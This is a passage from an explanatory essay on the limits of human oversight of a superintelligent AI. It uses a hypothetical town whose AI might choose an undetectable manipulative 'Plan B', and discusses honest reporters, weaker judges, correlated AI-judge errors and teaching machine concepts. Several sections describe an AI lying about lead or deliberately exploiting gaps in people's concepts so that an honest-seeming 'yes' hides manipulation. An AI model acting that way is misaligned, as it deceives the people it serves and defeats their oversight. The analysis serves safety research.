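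Narrow answers might be enough if people can put off the hard questions. Christiano and colleagues suggest that someone could use such answers to compare the people she might be in 24 hours. She would check that each of them has eaten and that nobody has hurt them, then pick the one she would most trust to make the next choice. That person would pick a successor in the same way. After many steps, the latest successor would have had time to learn about things the original person couldn't conceive of, and would judge the AI's plan. The AI would predict all these choices, so nobody would have to wait for them.

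The proposal requires no more of people than ordinary life does, since everyone who hopes to become wiser already relies on a chain of future selves, each of whom might go wrong. But Plan B would corrupt that chain at a point when everyone has eaten, nobody is hurt and nothing looks wrong.

### Noise and clever plans

Christiano and colleagues concede this. Their examples of subtle manipulation include a conversation with a skilled manipulator and a virus that transforms someone's long-term values but has few effects she could notice in the short term. The methods in their report can separate the ordinary explanation of an event from everything else, but they can't tell whether the rest is background noise or "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand". So even if their research succeeded completely, the residents' reporter could tell them whether the water contains lead and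 whether they will still be alive in ten years, but not whether Plan B is manipulating them.

They propose to deal with manipulation without asking about it. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for a woman to watch, and five years later the woman devotes herself to making paperclips. Beforehand, she had no strong preference among the many advertisements she might have seen. If nearly all the versions of her who saw other advertisements think the paperclip project is a bad idea, the version who likes it is an outlier. She can discount that version's opinion without knowing how the advertisement influenced her, or even that it did.

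The residents could do the same. Say the AI is considering 100 treatments that look equally good to the residents today. It predicts that in ten years the residents would refuse to hand the town council's powers to the AI under 99 of them, but would agree under the remaining one, Plan B. The residents now have a reason to reject Plan B that they can state entirely in their own terms.

An outlier may be right. If 99 of the treatments left lead in the water and one removed it, the residents who drank clean water might reach the unusual conclusion. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar problem about air. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, sanity would be the unusual outcome. They would therefore give extra weight to conditions that resemble the ones people are adapted to, so the AI would have to judge which resemblances matter. It would also have to predict what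 people would conclude in futures that will never happen, which an honest reporter may not be able to do. They offer the proposal as their best guess and say it needs much more work.

### Ants that direct humans

It is hard to give examples of options that no human could conceive of, because anyone who gave one would have conceived of it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer avoids this problem by putting humans in the position of the superintelligence. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what the ants want, as the ants understand it, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of humans living under different versions of this arrangement.

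In one version, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near an ant colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, release anteaters beside the colony and spear them, sometimes after they have eaten many ants. If the ants asked these humans whether they were killing anteaters, the humans could truthfully answer "yes". The ants have no concept of an anteater farm, so they could not have foreseen the problem or understood it afterwards.

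The memoir closest to the residents' situation describes humans who may only give information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and when a fungus strikes, the ants die. Humans in another memoir may act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. The residents could adopt the same rule and refuse every treatment they can't understand. This would protect them from Plan B, but it would also rule out any harmless treatment that is equally hard for them to understand.

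In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light. The Council's method applies the ideal-adviser account of well-being to ants. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand space travel would be very different from an ant. If the Council settled for maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants rather than theirs.

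People, like ants, form concepts to sort the options they have, so old concepts fit new options badly. "Defending the colony" is a good description of killing anteaters when the only ones that can be killed are those that wander in. The phrase doesn't settle whether breeding anteaters to kill them counts, because nobody who used it ever had to decide.

Conitzer acknowledges that humans and ants both evolved, whereas people would make an AI. He doesn't think this matters, because the analogy is about what such an arrangement would look like, not how it would arise. The more serious difference is that humans have language and culture, which may let them keep learning indefinitely. A superintelligence might then be ahead of people without being permanently beyond their understanding. Conitzer finds this fairly plausible but asks how anyone could be confident that humans could learn everything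 important with brains roughly like the ones they have now. He points to quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively after a century.

Physicists who can't picture quantum theory intuitively can still calculate with it and test its predictions very precisely, so people can sometimes check what they can't picture. Language also lets people talk about things they don't understand. The doctor in 1750 could ask about "whatever makes this well deadly" without a concept of bacteria, and no ant could ask an equivalent question. The ant analogy therefore exaggerates how helpless people would be, although it may be accurate for differences whose effects people couldn't name either.

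### A word that anyone can understand

The residents might say that they don't need to understand the process, because they asked a yes-or-no question and everyone understands "yes". They can even use ordinary English to ask about things they can't conceive of, as in "Would we object to this plan if we understood everything that you understand?"

They are right that the AI can communicate its verdict. If it honestly answers "no, you wouldn't object", and that is correct, its questioners have learned something, even though they can't follow what it is about. But to check the answer, they need something they can observe that would probably be different if the answer were false. A novice who is told that a chess move wins can't follow the analysis, but she can play the position out against a strong opponent. A resident who is told that she wouldn't object to Plan B has no such test. She can't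 ask fully informed residents, because none exist, and the residents of ten years from now will have been drinking the water. Her instruments give the same readings under both plans, so by Mahran's result they can't help her.

The AI's honesty gives the residents some reason to believe it, because if it knew they would object, it would have said so. But it might be wrong about what they would want, or mean something they wouldn't expect by "if you understood". A resident who understood everything a superintelligence understands would have changed far more than Plan B would change her. Her verdict may also depend on how the AI imagines her coming to understand it all, and the residents have no way to judge that choice.

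### Several translations that fit

So far the translator has had the correct rule $c$ for matching the AI's concepts to human ones. In practice, developers would have to find that rule, and the answers that people can confirm may not single it out. Suppose the AI distinguishes $n$ kinds of situation, and people can confirm the answer to some yes-or-no question in $m$ of them. The number of ways to answer the question in all $n$ situations that agree with every confirmed answer is

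$$2^{\,n-m}.$$

With 40 kinds of situation and 30 confirmed answers, 1,024 rules fit the answers, because each of the other 10 situations could be a yes or a no. A preference for simple rules would eliminate most of these as arbitrary, but several simple ones may remain. "Harmless" could mean that a treatment does nothing the residents would mind if they understood it. It could also mean that a treatment does none of the kinds of thing they have minded so far. Both meanings give the same answer for every treatment the town has ever used, but they give different answers for Plan B.

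A reporter that learned the second meaning would report the AI's real beliefs about the treatment, unlike a human simulator, but it would attach the word "harmless" to the wrong belief. A guarantee of honesty wouldn't rule out such a reporter. Native speakers correct people who are learning their language, but nothing inside the AI corrects a reporter that mistranslates one of the AI's concepts.

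The problem may be milder than this arithmetic suggests. *Natural Latents* (2025) points out that people manage to understand one another, that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise, and that different networks largely converge on similar ones. It also gives conditions that guarantee one agent can translate its concepts into another's. The temperature of a tank of gas roughly meets these conditions. You can find the temperature by measuring any one part of the tank, and once you know it, one part provides no further information about another. If two agents predict the same observations and one has a concept like this, the other's model should contain enough information to reconstruct that concept.

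The result is encouraging for diamonds and chairs, which leave the same evidence in many places. It helps less with Plan B, because the guarantee assumes two agents who make the same predictions, and a superintelligence would predict much that the residents can't. Whatever distinguishes Plan B from Plan A also leaves no evidence where the residents look.

### Where information about values would come from

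How people extend a concept to new cases depends partly on what they want it for, and labels on factual questions don't record that. Developers therefore can't count on avoiding these difficulties by training the reporter only on a large set of correct answers to plain factual questions, about diamonds, pipes and illnesses, and letting it extend the concepts itself.

Glucose has a mirror-image form that tastes just as sweet, but the body can't use it for energy. Suppose an AI replaces the glucose in a store with this form, and someone who has never heard of mirror-image molecules asks whether there is still sugar in the store. If she is making sweets, she would probably want the AI to say "yes", but if she is stocking a lifeboat, she would want it to say "no". A thousand correctly labelled examples from earlier stores wouldn't settle which answer to give, because the sugar in all of them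 was both sweet and nourishing.

A thought experiment makes the argument more general. Suppose a training method guaranteed that its reporter would never wrongly say "yes" and would always correctly answer at least one question that people couldn't have labelled. The developers could add each new answer to the training data and train again. If this process never stalled, the reporter would eventually get every case right, including those where people would first have to decide what they meant. Factual labels can't supply those decisions, so at least one guarantee must fail somewhere, unless the information came from another source.

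This argument is informal, and there are reasonable replies to it. Retraining a reporter on its own answers adds no new evidence, so the process may well stall. A reporter could also answer only what the labels settle and warn people that its answer leaves out something they have no concept for. But it would need some way to distinguish the omissions that are worth a warning. People wouldn't mind if an AI rotated a diamond in its vault, but they would mind a great deal if it replaced their food with a mirror-image version. A superintelligence's plans would nearly always involve something people have no concept for. If the reporter gave a warning every time, people would have to ignore the warnings or refuse nearly every plan.

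The AI could also learn about people's values from everything they have written and done, so the argument only rules out relying on factual labels alone. But if the AI uses its own model of human values to decide what "in your interest" means in new cases, the residents have to check that model too. If the model is slightly wrong about them, an honest "yes" will also be wrong, and it will sound the same as a correct one.

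### Telling the two failures apart

The residents may hear the same "yes" from an AI that hides something and from one that can't express it. They can tell the two apart by asking what would fix the problem. In a simpler case than Plan B, the treatment dissolves lead from the town's old pipes, and the AI knows this but says the water is clean.

| What changes | The AI lies about the lead | The AI is open about Plan B |
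|---|---|---|
| The AI loses every motive to deceive | It reports the lead | Its answer stays the same |
| The residents can see all the AI's beliefs | They find one about lead | They find a full description of the process but can't understand it |
| The residents become as capable as the AI | They can detect the lead themselves | They can understand the process and decide whether they mind it |

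Removing the motive to deceive doesn't identify every case of hiding, because a human simulator has no such motive and would still miss any lead that the residents' instruments missed. Seeing the AI's beliefs is a better test because it would expose the simulator as well as the liar. "Seeing" must mean only that the residents can look up every variable and its value. If it also meant understanding them, the residents would have become more capable questioners.

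Greater capability helps in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. A smaller change would help in only one: teaching the residents the one concept they lack, if somebody could, without changing the AI. It wouldn't help with the lead, because they already know what lead is and the AI would still be lying. With Plan B, they could ask an honest AI about the process by name and learn what they wanted to know from its answers.

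An AI could also exploit the gap deliberately, by choosing Plan B over an equally effective treatment because the residents have no concept for what Plan B does to them. It could do this while honestly answering every question they thought to ask. Without that motive, the AI would choose differently, but it still couldn't tell them any more about Plan B.

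## What a judge who draws fewer distinctions can establish

The residents can't tell Plan A from Plan B, but they still have to decide whether to accept the AI's "yes". Mahran gives a mathematical limit on how much a judge in their position can establish, however cleverly the judge reasons. A judge here is any person or AI that has to reach a verdict about another system.

### Situations that look the same

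Mahran describes a judge by the situations it can't tell apart. Write $P(s)$ for everything the judge perceives in a situation $s$. Two situations belong to the same class if the judge perceives the same thing in both:

$$s \sim s' \iff P(s) = P(s').$$

Each situation belongs to exactly one class, so the classes form what mathematicians call a partition. The judge knows which class she is in but not which situation within it, as if she knew her grid square on a map but not her position inside the square. Everything the residents perceive is the same under Plan A and Plan B, so the two plans fall into one class.

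A verdict $V$ is anything the judge works out from what she perceives, which means that $V(s) = g(P(s))$ for some rule $g$. The earlier point about the residents' instruments is an instance of Mahran's basic lemma, that every verdict is constant within a class. To prove it, take two situations $s$ and $s'$ in the same class. Then $P(s) = P(s')$, and so

$$V(s) = g(P(s)) = g(P(s')) = V(s').$$

The proof puts no restriction on $g$. So even if the residents hired brilliant statisticians or thought for a century, they would still have to approve both plans or reject both. If one plan deserves approval and the other doesn't, they will be wrong about one of them, and can only choose whether to risk approving the bad plan or rejecting the good one.

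A judge's classes are good enough for a task if no class contains two situations that deserve different verdicts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) adapts this condition from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's work on control systems. The doctor in 1750 couldn't tell one deadly species of bacteria from another, but she didn't need to, because she would have closed the well in either case. A class that contains both Plan A and Plan B fails the condition if the residents would object to only one of the plans once they understood both.

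Philosophers and economists have long used partitions to define knowledge. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, someone knows a claim if it is true in every situation in her class. So even if the AI is following Plan A, the residents don't know that it is, because Plan B is in the same class.

### A floor without a ceiling

The residents might test the AI to learn about it. One of Mahran's examples shows what they could find out. A marker grades worked solutions but reads only the final answer. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and an answer from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. The marker sorts them by answer into ten classes of two. She tests each student by handing over a solution and asking for one that looks the same to her.

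| What the student can tell apart | Result over all 20 solutions |
|---|---|
| The answer and the reasoning | Can pass every time |
| Only the answer | Can pass every time |
| Only the answer, but misreads 8 as 3 | Fails on some solution with answer 3 or 8 |
| The answer and the reasoning, but misreads 8 as 3 | Fails on some solution with answer 3 or 8 |

The first two students can get identical marks by always returning a valid solution with the right answer. Their marks show that they can tell the ten answers apart, but not whether they also read the reasoning. The other two must fail somewhere, because they give the same reply to a 3 as to an 8. The last student fails despite noticing something the marker misses, so a failure shows a particular gap, not that the student is less perceptive overall.

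Mahran proves this in general. Let $J$ be the judge and $X$ a system that can tell apart every pair of situations that $J$ can, and perhaps more. What $X$ perceives then settles what $J$ perceives, so there is a rule $c$ with

$$P_J(s) = c\big(P_X(s)\big).$$

The rule discards distinctions, as the translator's rule $c$ did when it turned the AI's situations into human ones. $X$ can always pass any test that $J$ can grade, meaning any test where the acceptable replies are the same for all cases within each of $J$'s classes. $X$ picks one acceptable reply for each class. When a case comes up, it uses $c$ to work out the class and gives that reply.

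The proof assumes that every case has at least one acceptable reply and that $X$ knows how the judge divides up the cases. It shows that the right replies exist, but not that a real system could work them out. A superintelligence that has studied the residents probably could.

A system that can't tell apart two cases with no acceptable reply in common gives both the same reply, so it gets at least one wrong. If the judge puts every case to the system and it passes them all, she can therefore conclude that it draws every distinction she draws. She can't conclude that it draws no others, because a system that draws a million further distinctions can also pass. Mahran also shows that no other test she can grade would reveal more about which distinctions the system draws, provided that each of her classes contains some reply the system could give.

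The asymmetry arises because nobody can recover a distinction once it has been discarded. Anyone can round a thermometer's readings from tenths of a degree to whole degrees, but nobody can get the tenths back from the rounded readings. The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general version in 1953. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) sets out his result that one source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision maker exactly when someone could reproduce the second by garbling the first.

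Suppose the residents test the AI on a thousand treatments whose effects they understand, and it approves every good one and rejects every bad one. They have learned that it can tell good treatments from bad in cases where the residents can too. But an AI that would choose Plan B and an AI that would refuse it could both get a perfect score. The residents couldn't fix this by adding Plan B to the test, because they wouldn't know which answer to mark correct.

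### Harder questions and further judges

More testing does make the floor more secure. A student who can't tell a 3 from an 8 might guess, and get both right by luck. If the student answers 3 with probability $\lambda$, the chance of answering 8 is at most $1 - \lambda$, so the chance of getting both right is at most

$$\lambda(1-\lambda) \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

If the marker presents each of the two solutions five times and the student guesses afresh each time, the chance of getting all ten right is at most $4^{-5}$, or about 1 in 1,000. Repetition makes a lucky pass unlikely, but it doesn't raise the floor. Harder problems, more time or a prize might improve the students' work, but the marker would still be reading only the final answer. For the same reason, the residents gain nothing by pressing the AI harder if it would give the same replies under the other plan.

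Mahran's rule is that another judge adds to what a group can tell apart only if that judge separates some pair of situations that nobody in the group already separates. A second marker who reads only the reasoning sorts solutions into just two classes, valid and flawed. She draws far fewer distinctions than the first marker, but together they can identify each of the 20 solutions. Similarly, the residents could detect Plan B with the help of one neurologist whose test gave a different result under it, but not by adding ten thousand more residents with the same instruments.

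Evidence from AI judges suggests that adding more of them often brings little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The models tended to make the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of any two. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

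$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on about 9 per cent of the items.

Kohli's experiment concerns a different way extra judges can help, by outvoting one another's mistakes. It doesn't test Mahran's rule directly, because the models could presumably tell the sentences apart and judged them wrongly for other reasons. But outvoting also fails when the judges share their mistakes, and judges who can't tell two situations apart will share any mistake that results.

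The residents might instead bring in a second superintelligence that can tell the plans apart, but they would also need a reason to believe its verdict on whether Plan B is in their interest. They could ask for proof that the second AI perceives enough to judge the first, but only a judge at least as perceptive could supply it, and the same question would arise about that judge. Nothing would warn the residents that their judges were inadequate, because a pass from a judge that draws too few distinctions looks the same as a pass from one that draws enough.

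### How much the residents should believe a "yes"

An answer alone can let a listener distinguish situations that otherwise look the same to them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cathy is at a barbecue with two other diners. She can see their faces but not her own, so if both of theirs are clean, she can't tell whether hers is messy. Suppose she knows that the cook makes an announcement if and only if at least one diner is messy. When she sees two clean faces, she can then conclude that hers is messy if she hears the announcement and clean if she doesn't.

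This works only because Cathy can rely on the cook. If he sometimes kept quiet to spare people's feelings, his silence would leave her unsure again. The residents are in that weaker position with their AI.

Suppose that before asking, they think there is a 0.7 chance that the AI is following Plan A and a 0.3 chance that it is following Plan B. They also think there is a 0.9 chance that it is honest, whichever plan it is following. An honest AI would say "yes" under Plan A and "no" under Plan B, and a dishonest one would always say "yes". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume for now that an honest AI knows what the residents would object to.

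| Situation | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, honest AI | 0.63 | "Yes" |
| Plan A, dishonest AI | 0.07 | "Yes" |
| Plan B, honest AI | 0.27 | "No" |
| Plan B, dishonest AI | 0.03 | "Yes" |

When the AI says "yes", the residents can rule out the third row. The remaining rows add up to 0.73, and Plan A accounts for 0.70 of that:

$$\Pr(\text{Plan A} \mid \text{"yes"}) = \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.70}{0.73} \approx 0.96.$$

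If the residents had thought the AI only 0.5 likely to be honest, the result would have been $0.70/0.85$, or about 0.82. If they had been sure it was dishonest, they would have stayed at 0.7. The water, the instruments and the answer are the same in all three cases, so the gain comes entirely from the trust they already had in the AI.

They can't test that trust by looking more closely, because they can't tell apart the three situations in which the AI says "yes". Asking "Are you honest?" doesn't help, because the AI will say "yes" in all three. The first "yes" should have slightly lowered their probability that the AI is honest, from 0.9 to $0.63/0.73$, or about 0.86, because a dishonest AI always says "yes" and an honest one sometimes says "no".

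A test kit that never raised a false alarm and missed one bad treatment in ten would also have raised the residents' confidence from 0.7 to 0.96. But they could measure how often the kit misses lead by testing it on water to which they had added lead. To measure how often the AI says "yes" to plans like Plan B, they would need plans they already knew were like Plan B, and they can't recognise any. They could look at the AI's record on questions whose answers they can check, but they would have to assume that it is equally honest on the questions they can't check.

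The 0.96 also depends on an honest AI saying "no" under Plan B. It might sincerely regard the altered judgement as an improvement, or answer through a translator that has no human concept for the process. Suppose an honest AI would say "yes" to Plan B half the time for reasons like these. The chance of a "yes" under Plan B then rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and the residents' belief in Plan A after hearing "yes" falls from 0.96 to $0.7/0.865$, or about 0.81. Doubts about what an honest AI means by "your interest" can therefore reduce their confidence about as much as serious doubts about its honesty.

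### Where the bound applies

Mahran's results concern what a judge or system can tell apart, not how well it performs. A photocopier makes different copies of different pages, so in this sense it tells them apart, though it understands none of them. Passing the marker's test therefore shows that a system draws at least certain distinctions, but doesn't establish a minimum level of skill. A system that can't tell a 3 from an 8 will get some sums wrong, but one that can may still be bad at arithmetic.

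The same is true of judges, so the residents may be worse off than the lemma implies. If the AI printed out the full chemistry of both plans, the residents could see that the documents differed on page 40. Because they could tell the plans apart, the lemma would no longer force them to give both the same verdict, but they still wouldn't know which plan to reject.

Real judges also make poor use of distinctions that are available to them. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues asked a language model to find errors in news summaries. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone, so guessing would score 0.5. Given the original article, the model scored 0.769. When the researchers added a correct human-written summary, its score fell to 0.618. The model could still have checked everything against the article,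 but it flagged many more correct sentences. Kumar and colleagues suspect that it was comparing them with the added summary, which left those points out.

Each judge's classes are also fixed in Mahran's model. If the residents bought a better instrument or learned a new concept, they would count as a different judge with different classes. The bound would still apply, but Plan A and Plan B might no longer fall in the same class. The bound therefore limits what the residents can establish as they are today, and leaves open how much they could improve.

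The classes are also exact, whereas real perception is often a matter of degree. A taster might be unable to notice one extra grain of salt in a glass of water, at every step from no grains to a thousand, and still easily tell the first glass from the last, so being unable to tell glasses apart doesn't sort them into classes. Small differences can also add up. Suppose that a meter reads slightly high in 50 homes out of 100 under Plan A and in 51 out of 100 under Plan B. One reading is almost no help in identifying the plan, but readings from about 27,000 homes would identify it with roughly a 5 per cent chance of error, whichever plan was in use. Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to graded perception. For the residents, the lemma depends on the assumption that Plan B leaves no trace at all in what they measure.

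A partition is also an awkward model of people who lack a concept. In the standard model of knowledge, anyone who doesn't know something knows that she doesn't know it. The residents have never thought of the process in Plan B, so they don't know that they are ignorant of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that standard models are ill-suited to representing this kind of unawareness, though philosophers dispute how far the problem goes. The lemma still holds, because an outsider can list which situations the residents confuse. The residents can't assign a probability of 0.3 to a process they have never thought of, but they can assign it to "something about this plan that we would object to if we understood it".

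Finally, the lemma applies to whatever the judge is shown, so showing her more can change the result. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, someone asked an AI about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The AI retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. Another model, acting as judge, saw only this reply and found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. The reply would have looked the same whether or not the passages gave a price. Once the judge could also see the passages, it found a range of $100 to $300 per square foot in one of them and flagged the error.

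Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested three AI judges on 1,100 claims. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but using it made far less difference than supplying the documents. In another test, a judge that saw only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source found nearly as many errors as one that saw all of it, though it raised a few more false alarms.

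A plan with a certificate (extra material that lets a weaker party test an answer) is likewise a new situation. Residents who can't tell Plan A from Plan B might still be able to tell Plan A with its certificate from Plan B with any certificate the AI could produce for it. But the residents' AI would supply the certificate itself, whereas the passages about house prices came from somewhere other than the AI under test. The certificate would help the residents only if the AI couldn't produce an equally convincing one for Plan B.

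## Whether the missing concepts can be taught

The residents can't tell Plan A from Plan B today, but the superintelligence might be able to teach them the concept they lack. Whether it can depends on why they lack it. The concept may be impossible for any human to understand, nobody may have explained it to them yet, or explaining it may take longer than they have.

### Closed minds and universal explainers

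The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that human minds may be closed to some truths. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A rat can't grasp some things a monkey can, and a monkey can't grasp some things we can, so it would be odd if we could grasp everything. McGinn's main candidate was the property that connects the brain to consciousness. We form concepts of experience by introspection and concepts of the brain by perception, and he thought neither method could lead us to that property. He saw nothing magical about it, and a different kind of mind might find it unremarkable.

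The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the term "epistemic boundedness" in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) for the idea that a mind's built-in structure limits which thoughts it can have. He expected any realistic psychology to imply such limits. He had argued earlier that to learn a concept from examples, a student has to guess what the examples have in common and test the guess, and that she can only guess something she can already represent. If so, teaching could combine her existing concepts in new ways, but it couldn't give her one that no combination of them expresses. The psychologist Susan Carey disagrees. She argues that children recite the number words before they know what most of them mean, and fill in the meanings later, so a word can come before the concept.

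The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view to McGinn and Fodor. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be understood. A general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper. He concludes that a more powerful mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, both of which we can increase with machines. He equates the claim that parts of nature are permanently beyond human explanation with belief in the supernatural.

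The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from computing to understanding. A clerk could work through a superintelligence's reasoning symbol by symbol and arrive at its verdict on Plan B without knowing what the reasoning was about. So Deutsch also needs the claim that human understanding has no limit. The history of science gives this some support, since people have come to understand a great deal that their ancestors had no use for. But McGinn could reply that this history includes only what people managed to understand.

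### The price of an explanation

A middle view is that every idea may be explainable in principle, but some explanations need more steps, memory or time than the questioner has. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) come close to this view in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They accept that ordinary words may be able to describe any concept an AI has, but say the description could be long and cumbersome.

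Suppose a concept sits on top of 30 layers of other concepts, and each definition uses two terms from the layer below. Someone who insisted on a definition in everyday words would need

$$2^{30} \approx 1.07 \text{ billion}$$

of them. At 200 words a minute, eight hours a day, she would finish reading in about 31 years, and she would have forgotten the beginning long before. A student who learned one layer a week, and treated each new concept as a single unit in the next lesson, would finish in 30 weeks. If each layer took her two years, she would need 60 years.

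A recent mathematical proof shows how long it can take to learn what an AI has worked out. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets computers check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they confirmed it was correct within about a day. But McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version runs to 60,000 pages. A mathematician who absorbed five pages a day, 250 days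 a year, would need 48 years to read it.

We can explain why nobody understands this proof yet without supposing that human minds are incapable of it. The 48-year estimate may also be far too high, because the first explanation of an idea is rarely the shortest. Alpöge did not try to keep the proof short and bets that most of it is unnecessary. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years, as reported in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

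Another AI proof was much easier to understand. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the same conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked it by October 19. The proof used hidden connections between old concepts and introduced no new ones, and some of the mathematicians studying it had pioneered techniques that it used. Plan B, however, relies on concepts that are new to the residents, and they didn't pioneer its techniques.

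The middle view explains both cases, but it doesn't refute McGinn. Study should eventually produce progress on an idea that is merely hard to learn, but it will never help a mind that is closed to the idea. A resident who had made no progress after five years couldn't tell whether the idea was hard or her mind was closed to it. If the town had to decide within a year, the difference wouldn't matter to her anyway.

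Where the limit is the time needed to learn, though, the residents could postpone the treatment, ask for a shorter explanation, or pay a few people they trust to spend years learning. Dividing the material among many people helps less. A hundred mathematicians could each read 600 pages in about half a year and look for errors, but none of them would understand the whole proof. To decide whether they would mind Plan B, the residents need somebody who understands enough of the process to see what it does as a whole.

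### What four grandmasters learned

The best evidence that people can learn an AI's concepts comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing only against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside it for concepts that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

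When AlphaZero considers a position, its neural network represents the position internally as a long list of numbers. It also searches through possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared the lists along the line it chose, $z_t^{+}$ at step $t$, with those along a worse line it had rejected, $z_t^{-}$. They treated a concept as a direction $v$ in the space of such lists, and looked for directions that were more strongly present at every step of the chosen line:

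$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

They preferred directions that drew on few of the network's numbers. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidates, including ideas that people already knew and patterns that fitted only a single position. The researchers filtered them in two stages:

1. *Teachability.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program's preferred move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
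2. *Novelty.* They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

Fewer than 18 candidates in every 1,000 passed both stages. The study therefore shows that people may be able to learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, after researchers have searched for teachable ones. The residents can't be so selective, because they need the particular concept that Plan B involves. In addition, the student in the first stage was another version of AlphaZero, so an idea that it learned easily might still be hard for a person.

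All four grandmasters had held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles illustrating three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but received no names or verbal explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
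|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the concepts and 24 of 51 afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero reached the same square in two moves, first using the bishop to provoke a black pawn into advancing. This weakened the black king so much that White could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

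The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, was statistically significant. A cruder calculation gives weaker evidence that the teaching worked. If teaching made no difference, and scores were equally likely to rise or fall on each of the ten concepts where they changed, at least eight would rise in about one in 18 experiments.

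A larger problem is that all four players received the teaching, so there was no control group. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may only have encouraged them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They did have a control for the AI student, which improved much less when trained on randomly chosen AlphaZero positions. Giving random positions to some of the grandmasters too would have helped to show whether they had learned the concepts or only become more adventurous.

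It is also unclear how foreign the concepts were to the players. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but didn't choose it. In those cases they could already conceive of the move and had to learn when to prefer it. The residents' difficulty with Plan B is more basic, because the process has never occurred to them.

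Go players also seem to have learned from machines. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human play had improved since superhuman programs appeared. But people can play better without being able to say what they have learned. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. In 2025 Hewitt and colleagues wrote that people still didn't understand the general concept behind that move.

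### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, but the residents want to ask questions about the process, so they would need words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose giving AI concepts new names. If people use a familiar word like "good" for something they find inside a model, they will tend to assume that the model's concept matches their own. A new word reminds them that it may not, and they can still combine it with ordinary language, for example to ask for a short answer that is good in the model's sense.

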